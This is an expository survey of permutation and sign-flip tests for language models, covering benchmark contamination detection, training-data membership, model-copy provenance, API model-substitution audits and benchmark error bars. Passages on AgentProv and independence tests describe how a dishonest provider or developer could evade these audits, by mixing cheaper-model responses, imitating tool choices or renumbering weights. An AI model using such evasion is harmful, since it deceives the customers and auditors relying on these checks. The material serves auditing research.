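The order of the questions in a file can serve as a canary. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, and training on a benchmark inflates a model's score. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, noticed that a model trained on a benchmark may also have memorised the order of the questions. If the order was arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, the published order is exchangeable with any other.

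The simplest version of the test calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, repeats this for random orders, and converts the published order's rank to a p-value with the usual formula. The model has to process the whole file again for each shuffle, so very small p-values take a lot of computation. They also require the published order to have a higher probability than nearly all the shuffles, which can be difficult if the model happens to assign high probabilities to some of them, such as those that put near-identical questions side by side.

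The sharded version divides the file into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block, it takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. A t test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. The proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, and the p-value is only approximate with a limited number of blocks.

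If someone had shuffled the file before publishing it, the analyst could run an exact test using log-probabilities already calculated. Within each block, the published order and its shuffles would be exchangeable, independently of the other blocks. The analyst could therefore pick one order at random for each block, add up their log-probabilities, and repeat this a million times. Ranking the published total among these random totals would give a p-value as low as one in a million without a t distribution.

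To measure how often the test detects contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | Rank test, 100 shuffles | Sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.099 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/101 for all | 2 × 10^-11 or less |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 1/101 for all | about 10^-38 or less |

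In a second experiment with one to seven copies, the detection threshold was around four. The test therefore misses most files that appear only once in the training data. The smallest p-values in the table also depend on the far tail of the t distribution, which 50 blocks are too few to check, but concluding that the model was trained on the file doesn't require that much precision.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models of the time, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on seven benchmarks. Of the 28 p-values, the only one below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. By chance alone, the smallest of 28 independent p-values would be that low about 3% of the time, and the researchers advise caution.

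The test can give false positives when a dataset's order isn't arbitrary, as it did on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Oren and colleagues ran the test on two models that could not have trained on MMLU: GPT-2, which is older, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical literature. At the 5% level, the test flagged 14 of the 57 files for at least one of these models, when chance would account for about six. Some of the files probably have a natural order, perhaps because related questions are next to each other, and any good language model will assign that order a higher probability. Leaving out the 14 files gave combined p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which Oren and colleagues treat as only suggestive.

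The test can't detect a model that learned the answers from a shuffled copy, a paraphrase or the textbook the questions came from, although a probe of the model's activations might. The test also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which some companies don't provide. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators shuffle their files before release and announce that they did. Shuffling would make the examples exchangeable by design.

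### Coin flips in a real training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders cannot make. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and its exact order. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how well the model predicted them. They flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to add to the training data.

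They then repeated a late stage of the model's training, covering 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments), with the chosen documents replacing 0.2% of the original chunks. They compared this run with the institute's own, which otherwise used the same data. For each document, they calculated the gain, which is how much higher its average log-probability per token was in the new run. The difference in gain between the two documents in a pair measures the effect of training on one of them.

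If training on a document had no effect, the coin flip would only decide which gain is subtracted from the other, so each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. This makes the sign-flip test exact here. In the one-group brain scans, the same test depended on the errors being symmetric and sometimes failed.

The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which a search for long verbatim overlaps found neither document in the earlier training data, and the model trained on the chosen document once. Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. The chosen document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs, and the average difference in gain was 40 times the null distribution's standard deviation.

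The effect is beyond doubt, but it can rarely be used to identify an individual document. Used as a detector, the gain had an AUROC of 0.767. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the untrained documents, it caught only 3.8% of the trained ones. Dividing each gain by its estimated standard error, an analysis the researchers added later, raised this to 8.8%. Attacks that used no comparison run did much worse, with AUROCs between about 0.52 and 0.57 on the matched pairs.

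Groups of documents are much easier to identify. The average difference within pairs was 0.71 standard deviations, so a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting it with about (2.49/0.71)², or 13, pairs. An outsider wouldn't have the exact comparison run. 14 pairs were enough when the comparison was a run on the same data in a different order, but it took 87 with the public version of the model from before this training stage.

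Documents in neither run's training data also became more probable. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.042 on average, while the effect of training on a paper was 0.023. Most of the added text was from arXiv, so the new run probably became better at predicting arXiv papers in general. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents would make this error even more likely. The error supports Zhang and colleagues' warning about comparison sets, in a case where the training data is known.

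A coin flip decided which paper in each pair to train on, but this didn't make every comparison fair. In one group of pairs, the researchers trained on the LaTeX source of one paper and compared it with text extracted from the PDF of its partner, so the papers differed in format as well as in whether they were used for training. Even the original run, which included neither paper, could separate the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.84. The researchers excluded this group from the pooled results.

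Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual member documents while keeping the false discovery rate at 5%. In pools where half the documents were members, the plain gain identified none of the 4,832 members, and the standardised version identified about 54 but also wrongly flagged three non-members. When only 5% of the pool were members, it identified almost none. A guarantee like Zhao and colleagues' can therefore be achievable but result in very few documents being flagged.

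Repeating papers in the training data helps detection more. The average effect on arXiv papers grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight. The last two figures are rough because each is based on about 100 papers the model wasn't trained on. These results all come from one small model at one stage of its training.

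### Copies of a model

Companies sometimes want to know whether another developer built a model from theirs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using randomness already present in training, so developers don't have to add any. Each layer of a network contains many hidden units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping units 17 and 52, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. The distribution of the random starting weights doesn't depend on the numbering, and standard training methods treat all the units alike, so every numbering of the finished network was equally likely.

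If a developer copies a network and trains the copy further, unit 17 of the copy will still resemble unit 17 of the original, but units with the same number have no special resemblance if the two networks started from separate random weights. The test renumbers the first network's units at random many times, recomputes the similarity each time, and ranks the real similarity among the results. This gives an exact p-value and requires no retraining. Only the first network has to meet the test's assumptions, so a company can compare another developer's model with its own without having to trust that developer.

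With 99 renumberings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit of one network with a similar unit of the other and calculates the rank correlation between their numbers. It converts each layer's correlation to a p-value with a t distribution, then combines the p-values across layers. This version needs no renumbering because the null distribution is the same for any two independent networks. The t distribution is an approximation, but very small p-values are possible because a layer with 1,000 units has more than 10^2,500 possible numberings, compared with Fisher's 70 arrangements.

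Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the faster version gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. One of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens after copying. Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading, because CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-word probabilities than two independent models did.

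"Independent" here means only that the models' random starting weights were independent. Two models trained on the same data count as independent, and so does a model trained to imitate another's answers, so the test can't detect that kind of copying.

A dishonest developer could defeat the exact test by renumbering the copy's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which relies on two weight matrices in each layer having to share the same numbering. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once for each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. Renumbering changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The test also works across architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were reused in a smaller model.

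No symmetry guarantees that the second test's p-values are valid. Two independent networks could produce similar pairings if, for example, units that are unusual in one matrix also tend to be unusual in the other. Zhu and colleagues checked this on the 141 unrelated pairs and found p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. This is good evidence that the test is calibrated at thresholds like 0.05, where about seven of the 141 pairs should pass by chance. But 141 pairs drawn from only 21 models are too few to show whether a p-value of one in a million really occurs that rarely. For related pairs, the p-values were again around 10^-308 or less, so moderate calibration errors wouldn't have changed any conclusion.

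A method for finding a target model's ancestors among a list of candidates depends much more on the analyst's choices. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure how much each candidate's responses differ from the target's, then shuffle these distances among the candidates for each prompt. This assumes that all unrelated models are equally far from the target, but two unrelated models of similar size and quality may well give more similar answers than a large model and a small one. The candidates are in effect a reference family, so the p-value depends on which models the analyst includes.

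### Which model is behind an API?

Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights, and a provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this substitution by comparing the provider's tool choices with those of a trusted copy of the model. Each of its 20 templates describes a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar services. The auditor sends each template 50 times to the provider and 50 times to the trusted copy, then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of choices.

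To obtain the null distribution, the auditor pools the 100 responses to each template, randomly relabels 50 as the provider's, and recalculates the total, repeating this 1,000 times. The auditor shuffles labels only within each template because a response about calendars isn't exchangeable with one about email. The way the data were collected makes the labels exchangeable if both sources have the same choice probabilities and each response is independent.

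The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. The researchers also added hidden instructions to five models, as providers often do, without changing the weights. The test reported a difference in 1 of 15 of these comparisons, while two earlier tests based on the wording of answers reported one in 10 and 8. With only 15 comparisons, the new test's true rate of reporting a difference in such cases could be as high as about 30%.

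These rejections are wrong about the model's identity, but the permutation tests correctly rejected their null hypothesis, which is that the two sources respond with the same probabilities. A hidden instruction can make those probabilities differ even when the model is the same. Tool choices work better because hidden instructions seldom affect them, not because their p-values are more accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore say that a rejection doesn't prove substitution.

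A provider can also pass the test while cheating. When Wang and colleagues mixed responses from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test detected the substitution when 40% of requests went to GPT-4o, but not when half did. They also trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed the test on the templates it was trained on but failed on new ones (p = 0.013), so auditors need to keep some templates private.

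## A contamination probe whose correction was itself uncertain

The order test by Oren and colleagues misses a benchmark that entered the training data in a different order or wording, but a model's activations might still differ between questions it was trained on and questions it wasn't. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) introduces a test for this difference. The test worked on simulated activations, but its one significant result on real models depended on a correction that was noisier than the null distribution.

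Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, had already trained a probe for this purpose. It had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, where dates alone separate most members from non-members. Oren and colleagues had released models that they deliberately trained on benchmarks. On those models, where member and non-member questions came from the same source, the probe's AUROC was only 0.540 for a benchmark included once and 0.519 for one included twice.

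### A fair reference set

Braun's test trains a linear probe at each layer to distinguish suspect benchmark items from reference items that the model presumably never saw. The probe uses activations from before the answer, because activations that include the answer might show only that the suspect questions are easy for the model. Contamination is one possible explanation for high scores, so a probe that detects high scores can't provide separate evidence of contamination.

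The probe will use any difference between the sets, including topic and length. Braun therefore trains a second classifier on the text alone as a baseline. Its inputs are averaged word vectors, short character sequences, simple counts such as the share of digits, and measures of how well an unrelated model predicts the text. Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's accuracy.

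Braun also requires the two sets to be exchangeable if there is no contamination, so that nobody could tell from an item's text which set it belongs to. There are three ways to achieve this, from most to least reliable:

- **Random injection.** Someone splits a pool of questions at random before training and adds one part to the training data. The random draw makes the sets exactly exchangeable, but it requires control over training.
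- **A commissioned twin.** Writers produce new questions to match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, matches the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K on human solve rate, number of steps and size of the answers. The sets are exchangeable only if the writers matched everything that matters.
- **A held-out split.** The reference items come from a part of the same corpus that the developer set aside. This fails where the text drifts over time, as it does in some parts of the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models.

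Most benchmarks have no such reference set. Braun recommends that creators hold back a random share of the questions at release, which would take little effort and give later auditors the most reliable kind of reference set.

### Why the probe's lead over the baseline misleads

Braun tested the procedure on artificial activations with 12 layers, 200 suspect items and 400 reference items. The sets differed as text, but in the runs that measured false positives there was no memorisation. The obvious statistic was the largest excess separability at any layer. Its false positive rate depended on how many features Braun gave the text baseline:

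| Features in the text baseline | Accuracy of the text baseline | False positives, largest excess | False positives, contrast across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 61% | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 99% | 2.5% |

Extra features make the useful ones harder to find, so the baseline's accuracy falls and the probe's lead grows. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because both classifiers then score about 50% however many features they have.

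Braun replaced the probe's lead with a contrast across layers,

T = Σ wₗAₗ,

where Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l and the weights wₗ rise with depth and add up to zero. The text baseline has the same accuracy at every layer, so subtracting it changes nothing. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 55%, 57% and 60%, for example, T is 5 points whatever the baseline scores. The idea is that differences in wording are already present at the input, while traces of memorisation should appear deeper in the network.

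This works only if differences in wording are equally easy for the probe to read in every layer. When Braun made them up to 50% easier to read in deeper layers, the contrast gave a false positive in 72% of runs. In a second simulator, noise built up from layer to layer, and the probe's accuracy fell from 75% at the input to 66% at the last layer. This made the contrast negative even without any memorisation, and the test couldn't detect real effects.

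### The placebo baseline

To correct for this, Braun estimates what the profile would look like without memorisation. The analyst splits the reference items into two groups by some surface feature of the text, called the surface key, and trains probes to tell the groups apart. The model has seen neither group, so any change in accuracy with depth must come from the text. A search picks the split whose accuracy at the input layer is closest to that of the real comparison. The corrected statistic is

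T_adj = Σ wₗ(Aₗ − Pₗ),

where Pₗ is the accuracy on the placebo split at layer l.

In the setting where the uncorrected contrast had a 72% false positive rate, the corrected contrast had a 5% rate. Across six settings, the corrected contrast gave 23 false positives in 360 runs, or 6.4%, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%. The placebo needs as many items as the real comparison because accuracy depends on sample size. With half as many placebo items, the false positive rate in one simulator was 22% instead of 7%. Braun therefore asks for twice as many reference items as suspect items.

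Epidemiologists call such comparisons negative controls. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using them to detect a bias and using them to remove it, which takes stronger assumptions. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2022) discusses research on whether minimum wages affect deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. That research used college graduates as a placebo group because few of them hold minimum-wage jobs. Subtracting the association found among graduates removes the bias only if the bias is as large among graduates as in the group being studied.

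The subtraction also adds noise. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, their recommended method removed a bias of about 1.2 but raised the standard error from about 0.17 to about 0.45. That was worthwhile because the bias was much larger than the added error.

### Refitting at the cost of one multiplication

Braun compared two ways of measuring the contrast's random variation. An item bootstrap, which resamples the existing items with replacement but keeps the trained probes, had a false positive rate of up to 9%. A permutation test that refitted the probes after each shuffle stayed at or below 2.5%. The evidence against the bootstrap is weaker than that against the other rejected choices, because with 40 to 60 runs per setting, 9% is about four or five false positives where two or three would be expected. But the bootstrap leaves out the variation from training the probes.

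Refitting at every layer after every shuffle would normally take hours. Braun avoids this by using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If X holds the training activations, y the labels (+1 or −1) and λ the penalty, the prediction for a held-out item with activations x is

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Everything before y depends only on the activations, so for each held-out item it is a fixed row of numbers, one for each training label. Stacking these rows gives a matrix S, and Sy contains all the held-out predictions. After each shuffle, the analyst multiplies S by the shuffled labels to get exactly the predictions that retrained probes would make. Methods whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels are called linear smoothers. Logistic regression isn't one, so it has to be refitted after each shuffle.

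With 1,000 items in each set and 2,048 activations per item, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and running 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4, for a total of about 9 seconds. Braun estimates that the same shuffles would take 1.9 hours with refitting. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, had used the same property to test classifiers of brain recordings, and found this method up to 10,000 times faster than retraining.

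The shortcut requires a fixed penalty. Braun chooses the penalty on an inner split of the training data. If that choice depends on the labels, repeating it after each shuffle would require one matrix for each candidate penalty.

### Audits of real models

Braun first audited two small Pythia models. On GitHub and Wikipedia text from the Pile, the text baseline was 49% to 52% accurate, so the held-out split seems to have been fair. On WikiMIA, the baseline was 86% accurate. Braun's contrast was significant there for both models, but the rules allow no verdict when the text alone separates the sets so well.

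Placebo accuracy varied across layers by 3 to 4 percentage points in the four Pile audits, and by 13 and 29 points in the two WikiMIA audits. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between this range and the text baseline's accuracy, and concludes that the correction is largest where it is most needed. But the six audits form two clusters, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile. Among the Pile audits, the range was smaller where the text baseline did better.

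None of the Pile audits was significant, which Braun takes as a sign that the test works as it should, since Pythia saw most of the Pile only about once. However, the four p-values (0.94, 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00) are so high that they would be unlikely by chance, even though some of the audits used the same items. The correction probably subtracted too much, because splitting the reference items by a surface feature tends to create some difference between the groups, while two fair sets may have none.

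The most reliable audit used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added 1,000 randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, to the training data and left out the rest. Braun compared the added questions with the omitted ones in two models, one trained on seven copies of the added questions and the other on 50. The probe used either the full record of each item, about 44 words, or only the question, about 7 words.

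| Copies | Text used | p | Correction's standard deviation ÷ null's | p with widened null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 would pass Holm's correction for four tests, which requires 0.0125. But there were reasons to doubt the result. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, and the shorter text gave a contrast of the opposite sign on the same items. The contrast was also significant only after the placebo correction.

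### A correction noisier than the null

The placebo depends on a random split and a search. When Braun repeated both with eight random seeds for each audit, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. The permutation test left out this variation because it calculated the correction once and used the same value in every shuffle.

To account for the correction's uncertainty, Braun widens the null distribution by adding to each shuffled result a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the correction's measured standard deviation. That standard deviation is 1.31 times the original null's. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, so the null becomes √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, times as wide. On a normal curve, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, or a p-value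 of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. By the same calculation, the original test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 16% of the time. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* widens the null in a similar way for drug side effects, adding the variance of the estimated bias to the sampling variance.

The new p-value is rough because a standard deviation estimated from eight values could easily be 50% too low or too high. On its own, the ratio of 1.31 is compatible with p-values from about 0.03 to 0.20, although the similar ratios in the other three audits make the low end less likely. Repeating the split also doesn't show how the correction would change with different reference items. Braun treats results this close to the threshold as unresolved.

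The problem did not show up in the simulations because their surface key closely tracked the property that made the artificial items differ. In real text, the analyst has to guess which feature matters, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. When Braun made the simulated key worse, the correction's standard deviation rose about twentyfold. In an earlier simulation, a poor key had lowered the test's power from 0.825 to 0.450 while false positives stayed at or below 5%, so Braun had concluded that a poor key could hide real effects but not produce false ones.

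None of the audits found evidence of contamination that Braun accepts, even with 50 copies, although Oren and colleagues' order test had detected the same PIQA questions with a p-value of about 10^-38. The questions may have left a trace that a linear probe can't detect, or the trace may be too small. In simulations, Braun's test had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one to two percentage points between the input layer and the peak. It is less sensitive on real text because the correction is noisier there.

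### What each shuffle has to repeat

A permutation test accounts only for variation from the steps repeated in each shuffle. Braun refitted the probes in each shuffle but reused the correction, so the p-value didn't reflect the uncertainty in that estimate. The same mistake can occur without shuffling, for example when a language model grades another model's answers and a researcher corrects the score for the grader's errors but treats the correction as exact.

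Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 50%, the grader will mark 60% of answers as correct. The usual correction recovers the true figure:

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50.

But researchers have to estimate the 90% and 70% from answers that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. With 10,000 test answers, plus 100 correct and 100 wrong answers graded by people, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Treating the two rates as exact would give 1.6 points. Adding more test answers would barely reduce the 9-point margin. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that with few human-graded answers, both the corrected score and its interval can become unstable.

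Recomputing a correction in each shuffle can make a test exact even if the correction is poor. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) states that the data must be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Under this condition, a bad correction reduces power but doesn't raise the false positive rate. The PIQA audits meet the condition because a random draw decided which questions to add. Braun could have rebuilt the placebo after every shuffle, but the matrix shortcut would no longer suffice because each shuffle would put different items in the placebo.

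A simpler option for the PIQA audits was to drop the correction. The random draw had already removed any systematic difference in wording, so shuffling the labels gives an exact test of the uncorrected contrast. That contrast was not significant for the audit in question. The correction is useful when the sets differ as text, but then even recomputing it in each shuffle doesn't make the test exact, because the shuffled sets don't reproduce that difference. Ai and Niu show that some tests of this kind remain approximately valid in large samples if the analyst adjusts for the known differences and studentises the statistic, as Chung and Romano did. This works only if the analyst has measured the differences that matter, which Braun's surface key also has to capture.

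## Benchmark scores and error patterns tested by shuffling

A benchmark score depends partly on luck, even if the model never trained on the questions, because a different set of questions would give a different score. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. They are both right or both wrong on 88. Only A is right on 10 of the others and only B is right on the remaining 2, so A leads by 8 points.

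To run the sign-flip test, we subtract B's score from A's on each question. This gives 88 zeros, ten +1s and two −1s. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the 12 disagreements matter. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, and all 2^12 = 4,096 patterns of signs are equally likely. A wins all 12 disagreements in 1 pattern, 11 in 12 patterns and 10 in 66 patterns. That makes 79 patterns in which A does at least as well as it actually did, so the one-sided p-value is 79/4,096, or about 0.019. An analyst who had not predicted the winner also has to count the 79 patterns in which B wins at least 10 disagreements, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.039.

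The sign-flip test probably went wrong on some brain scans because the errors were not symmetric around zero. With right-or-wrong scores, equal accuracy guarantees symmetry, because each difference is −1, 0 or +1 and the expected difference is zero only if +1 and −1 are equally likely. But the test also assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger population. Benchmark designers rarely draw questions at random, so the analyst usually has to imagine that population. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without such a population, the gap on these questions is a fixed number and there is nothing to test.

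The exact test is conservative when there are few disagreements. Nine or more wins out of 12 would happen 7.3% of the time by chance, so A needs ten wins to get a one-sided p-value below 0.05, and the actual false positive rate is 1.9%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 20 to 100 questions and found that the two-sided test had a false positive rate of 1.0% at a nominal 5% level. Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant, which counts only half of the patterns that tie with the real result. In the example, that means 13 + 33 = 46 patterns, or p = 0.011. In the simulations, mid-p detected real differences 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the exact test, and its average false positive rate was 1.9%. However, mid-p doesn't guarantee that the false positive rate stays within the nominal level, and the rate reached 7.7% in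 the worst setting.

### Error bars from the normal curve

Most researchers who report uncertainty use the normal approximation instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the method for language models. The standard error of A's lead is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by √100, which is 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lead, from 1.4 to 14.6 points. The corresponding one-sided p-value is 0.009, about half the exact p-value.

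Suppose model A scored 80% and model B 72%. If we treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −3.8 to 19.8 points, which includes zero. Comparing the models question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both. Miller therefore recommends this comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

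Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples, makes error bars too narrow in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated answers to between 3 and 100 questions, and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

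Extreme scores cause the most obvious failures. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals. For a single model, they start by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S correct answers to N questions, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval is 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, an older non-Bayesian formula, gives 84% to 100%, and they found that it works about as well when the questions are independent. They favour Bayesian methods mainly for harder cases, such as paired models or questions that share a passage, where they found no ready-made alternative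 that worked in small samples.

Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the distribution it assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the normal ones. But Arawjo found that the false positive rate of a Bayesian test for paired right-or-wrong scores, nominally 5%, rose from 2.1% with 20 questions to 9.4% with 100. For comparing two models on independent questions, the sign-flip test is simpler, and its false positive rate can't exceed 5% at any sample size.

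### Questions that share a passage

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²),

where a deviation is a question's score minus the average score and n is the number of questions. If errors within a group tend to go the same way, the deviations add up before the squaring, and the standard error grows.

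Miller compared the two formulas on results from Anthropic's models. The last column converts the clustered error into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
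| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |

In the sign-flip test, the analyst adds up the differences within each group and flips the sign of each total. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* gives the general rule that all observations in a block change sign together. Suppose the 12 disagreements between A and B came from five passages, with totals of +4, +3, +3, −1 and −1. This leaves 32 patterns of signs instead of 4,096. The sum is at least 8 in four of them, so the one-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. A's lead is no longer significant, even though the models' answers are the same as before.

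*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used this test on seven models that had to configure software so that it would run. Its 136 tasks fall into 14 families, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 patterns. The best model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, solved 102 tasks. Its lead over the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.0015 (24 of the 16,384 patterns). Its three-task lead over Claude-Sonnet-5 had a p-value of 0.59.

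The number of groups limits how small the p-value can be. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, note that a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six groups. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The groups also have to be independent. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) shows that the test rejects too often if the analyst defines the groups so narrowly that they remain positively correlated. This can happen when questions are grouped by passage but several passages come from the same book. Because a group's total can take many values, equal accuracy also no longer guarantees symmetry.

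With few groups, the sign-flip test loses power, while error bars tend to be too narrow. Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into a template and generates variants with different details. Every evaluation used 100 problems. The last two columns show how often 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool of problems.

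| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary interval | Interval from resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74. With ten variants per template, the formula used earlier for template-generated sentences multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Resampling whole templates helps, but ten are too few to show how much templates differ. In another test, Qiu took all 40 coding tasks from a single software project, and the resampled intervals never contained the full benchmark's score. Widening the ordinary intervals to match a correlation estimated from other questions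 or earlier models' results restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for evaluations concentrated on a few sources.

### Small leads on leaderboards

Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the differences between the two models' scores. With σ² = 1/9, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 969 questions. The variance in the example with models A and B was almost the same, so their 100 questions could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 or 10 points.

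Kotawala applied this standard to public leaderboards, calling a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than the formula requires for a gap of that size. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved. An unresolved gap can still be significant at the 5% level, because this much stricter standard requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

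When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. Grouping by subject is appropriate if another version of the benchmark would cover different subjects, because the choice of subjects then affects the scores by chance, but not if it would cover the same subjects in the same proportions. On a set of 500 maths problems, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals had 58% coverage when each sample contained a random selection of topics and difficulty levels, and 99% when the mix was fixed.

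One of Kotawala's cases shows that the exact and approximate tests can disagree about significance at the 0.05 level even with thousands of questions. Two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value was 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. The evidence for a difference is practically the same under both tests.

### Decoys for error patterns

A total score doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. An auditor can look for patterns by comparing error rates on, say, long and short questions, but after checking dozens of properties will probably find some large differences by chance, as can happen when trying a probe on every layer. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report:

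1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set.
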